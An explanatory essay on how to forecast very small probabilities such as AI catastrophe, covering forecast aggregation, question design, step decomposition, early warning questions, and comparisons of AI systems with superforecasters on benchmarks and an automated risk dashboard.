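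Extremizing a 1% forecast by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 gives 0.10%. This forecast is about right in the first case, ten times too low in the second and 90 times too low in the third. Many forecasters of AI catastrophe start from the fact that no technology has killed a tenth of humanity, then raise their estimate because of something particular to AI. If their reasons are independent, the group's forecast should be higher than its members' forecasts, and extremizing would move it the wrong way.

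Satopää and colleagues grouped people by self-rated expertise and gave each group one correction constant for all 166 political questions, choosing the values that scored best once the answers were known. In their model, multiplying a crowd's log-odds by a constant of 1.5 amounts to assuming that its members' log-odds are on average only two-thirds as large as the evidence supports. Half of the questions were open for 72 days or less, so a constant that works for them may not work for a question about 2100.

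The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Part of each answer may therefore reflect a general outlook, which people with similar backgrounds often share. Adding more such people does not cancel an error they share, and extremizing makes it larger.

### Ladders of familiar risks

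The public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds than when asked for percentages, so the form of the question can matter more than the method of pooling answers. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, set out the Forecasting Research Institute's plans for studying this. Morris writes that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible but overweight them when asked to think about them. Asking people about a rare event therefore changes the opinion the question is meant to measure.

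One remedy is to ask whether the event is more or less likely than a familiar one. The comparisons might range from rolling a six, through dying in a car accident, to being killed by lightning. A reader who commented on the plans suggested asking first for the order of magnitude and then for a figure within it. If the possible answers cover eight orders of magnitude, three "more or less likely" comparisons are enough to find the right one.

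A ladder can also pull answers towards its rungs, much as a single reference figure shifted people's estimates of deaths from different causes. Researchers could check for this by giving two groups ladders with different rungs and comparing their answers.

The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from all diseases at 1%, and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, could be told that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the extinction risk from disease, and asked whether they agree. Another reader wanted questions about intermediate death tolls. The XPT counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, which would mean killing 99.99994% of people. Participants may have been picturing a disaster that kills 99% of people, which would leave 80 million survivors.

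These aids can make answers more consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Morris therefore proposed testing whether forecasters with good records contradict themselves when judging tiny probabilities, and whether their judgements are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true chances. Lee, Merrill and colleagues have since used simulated cities to test AI models in the second way.

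### Breaking an event into steps

People have much more practice with probabilities of 10% or 30% than with one in a million, so it can help to split a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely given the one before. Engineers did this for nuclear reactors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to a language model's chance of producing a particular harmful output, which may be between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Running the model and counting those outputs would take far too many runs, so the method sets a series of rising score levels, estimates the chance that an output that passes one level also passes the next, and multiplies the results. A one-in-a-million output could then be split into six steps of one in ten, each of which can be estimated from a few hundred samples.

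Researchers can sample a language model repeatedly, but they can't rerun the world, so someone has to judge the probability of each step toward a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from the first hazard to the final harm for six dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. A map like this shows where people disagree. Two forecasters whose estimates of the total probability differ by a factor of 50 may agree on every step but one.

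When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of several steps, the errors multiply too. If the forecaster answers 15% for each of six steps whose true chance is 10%, the product is 11 times too high. If errors of the same size fall randomly in either direction, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Breaking an event into steps therefore helps most when people's errors on different steps are unrelated. The estimate also covers only the routes to the event that the forecaster lists, and listing more routes tends to raise the total probability, as Tversky and Koehler found.

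Each step after the first is a conditional question, such as how likely an attack is to succeed if someone attempts it. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts he consulted in November 2026 thought the models had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. Human analysts have no settled method either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five research traditions, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and ended with an agenda of open questions.

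### Questions that resolve soon

A forecast for 2100 can be linked to events that people will see much earlier. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and puts the chance of some warning sign by 2030 at 10%. They say the sign would raise their estimate to 11%. The two cases have to average out to 2%, so

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × *y* = 2%,

which makes *y* 1%. This person must halve their estimate if 2030 arrives without the warning sign. People often say what would alarm them without noticing that its absence should reassure them, and the calculation makes them state both.

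A warning sign can settle a dispute only if the two sides give it different probabilities. If sceptics give it a 5% chance and worried experts 50%, its appearance favours the worried side by ten to one, and its absence favours the sceptics by about two to one. If both sides give it 30%, the outcome favours neither. The XPT had this problem. Its short-term questions included how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, and on many of them superforecasters and experts gave similar answers while disagreeing strongly about extinction. Morris concludes that at least some of these questions failed as early warnings, and that organisers should reward good questions as carefully as good forecasts.

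The institute also planned to have opponents agree in advance on which results would change their minds, and to ask them afterwards whether their minds had changed. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows the benefit of asking in advance. When models turned out to have passed the virology test, readers could compare the experts' earlier answers with what they said next.

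### AI systems as forecasters

All these aids take time, and skilled forecasters are few and expensive. AI systems are cheaper and have improved quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. Nine months later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores.

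The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal skill or a modest lead for either side.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came mostly from people working alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of the human data as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

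The other objection matters more for small probabilities. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and contestants see the market's price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score for submitting that price unchanged. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% earns 50 points, copying the price earns 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both lower than copying. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and after allowing for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it.

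Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A system can score well on those questions by keeping the market price. No market provides a reliable price for an AI catastrophe, so a system has to estimate that small probability itself.

Metaculus compares AI systems with people on questions where the AI systems can't copy the people's forecasts. Its score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome, so zero means a tie. In spring 2025, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points by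 summer, though four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot. A pool of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding forecasters makes a crowd worse if most of them are weak.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026, but treats this as an exhibition result. de Neufville works with a company that builds such agents. Their main advantage, in his view, is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in past frequencies and detailed research, and one agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. That should help with rare events whose past frequency somebody has recorded.

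### What near-ties show about forecasts close to zero

Bots can tie with professionals on Metaculus's score and still make large errors on rare events. Suppose all 99 spring questions had concerned events with a 1% chance, and the professionals had said 1% while the bots said 0.1%. The bots would outscore the professionals by 0.9 points on each question where the event didn't happen and trail by 230 on each one where it did. Their expected deficit would average 1.4 points per question, well within the confidence interval. There would also be a 37% chance that none of the events happened and the bots won.

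There is little direct evidence on this part of the scale. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated. It gave 36 events a chance under 10%, averaging 5.4%, and seven of them (19%) happened. If the forecasts had been accurate and the questions independent, the chance of seven or more happening would have been less than 1%.

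The other models' results are harder to interpret. Events that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave about a 96% chance happened only 34% of the time, and it made one forecast below 50%. It was probably reporting confidence in its own answer, which was often "no", instead of the chance of a "yes".

Opus 4.5's small probabilities were too low, while the models tested on Lee and colleagues' simulated cities overestimated the chance of rare events. Random error could produce both results, because Nel sorted events by the stated probability, and 40% of the events on that list happened, while Lee and colleagues sorted them by the true chance. Nel's models also answered from a short description, while later systems do their own research, so the 19% figure probably overstates the error of the best systems in late 2026.

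Good Judgment offers an example from the other end of the scale. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while markets put it in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters scored better. But a forecast of 100% always beats one of 92% when the event happens, so one success is almost no evidence that 100% was justified. If the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters' log score would have been infinitely bad.

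### An automated estimate of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI systems' estimates of catastrophic risk. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the dashboard, which updates weekly. Four models each choose their own web searches, read the results and submit probabilities with a short explanation. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the highest-scoring models in their families on a general index of AI capability. The headline figure is the median of the four estimates, and AIRO defines a catastrophe by the same death toll as the XPT and LEAP.

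| Deadline | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The AI models' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of LEAP's human experts. They also imply a yearly risk of about 0.01% in the first year, 0.14% for the rest of the period to 2030, 0.28% from 2031 to 2050, and about half that afterwards. On the assumption that AI would improve faster than the models had forecast over the following six months, their estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%.

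For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reports estimates from four models, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median is 6%, so the other two estimates must be between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above that of Opus 5. The mean is 5.25% and the geometric mean of odds is about 4.5%, but extremizing by 1.5 would cut the estimate to about 1%. That correction is poorly suited to four models that come from two companies and were trained on much of the same text.

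AI systems' parity with superforecasters does little to validate these figures. Cassi's specialised system had the strongest claim to parity, but AIRO uses general models, which Alexander estimates are about six months behind specialised ones. The parity tests used questions that resolved within months or a couple of years, and many of those questions came with a market price. A system could nearly tie with superforecasters on them and still be off by a factor of ten on probabilities near 0.1%. Human and AI forecasters have also both been repeatedly wrong about AI progress.

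The dashboard may not be independent of human opinion either. Models that search the web can find the XPT's medians, LEAP's reports and well-known researchers' p(doom) figures. If they start from these estimates and adjust them, as contestants on ForecastBench can do with market prices, AIRO's agreement with human experts to within a factor of three is weak evidence that either set of estimates is accurate. The institute could test this by running the same models with and without access to published estimates, as ForecastBench does with prices.

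### Testing rare forecasts by the thousand

AI systems could help more by forecasting rare events on questions that do resolve. Checking whether a stated 0.1% is too high takes about 3,000 questions. At ten minutes each, a person would need 500 hours to answer them, but many copies of an AI system can work on them at once.

The questions have to come from a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody picks them because something happened. One rule might be to ask, for each of 190 countries and each month, whether there will be a coup, which yields 2,280 questions a year. Others could cover bank failures, large earthquakes by region or the sudden death of a head of government. Suppose a system gives each of 10,000 such events a probability of 0.1%. If the forecasts are right, about 10 should happen, and chance variation would leave the number between 4 and 17 more than 95% of the time. If the true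 rate were 0.3%, about 30 would happen.

Recording errors would be easier to handle than in most tests. If a clerk or a program wrongly marked one in 1,000 non-events as having happened, the ten false events would double the count, but a person could check all of the roughly 20 "yes" answers by hand. Missed events matter much less, because losing 1% of the ten real events would change almost nothing.

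Related questions are a bigger problem. A war can cause coups in several countries, and a financial crisis can close dozens of banks in a month. If 3,000 questions fall into groups of 30, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much evidence as 770 independent questions. A system could also be calibrated just by forecasting the average rate for every country, so researchers would need to compare its record with that simple rule.

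Parts of this already exist. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a small contest for bots that runs every two weeks. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*. AIRO also covers epidemics, cyber incidents and harm from misaligned AI at several levels of severity, and the milder events could resolve within a few years. But its weekly updates won't add much evidence, because 26 weekly forecasts for the same half-year mostly concern the same events.

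A good record on coups would show that a system can distinguish 0.1% events from 1% events, but not that this skill carries over to AI. To test that, the list should include several hundred AI milestones that the system rates as very unlikely. If events given 1% happened 1% of the time in politics and finance but 10% of the time in AI, that would be direct evidence of inversion. Among 300 AI questions given 1%, about 30 events would happen instead of the expected three. The questions would have to span several years, because most milestones in any one year depend on the same pace of progress.
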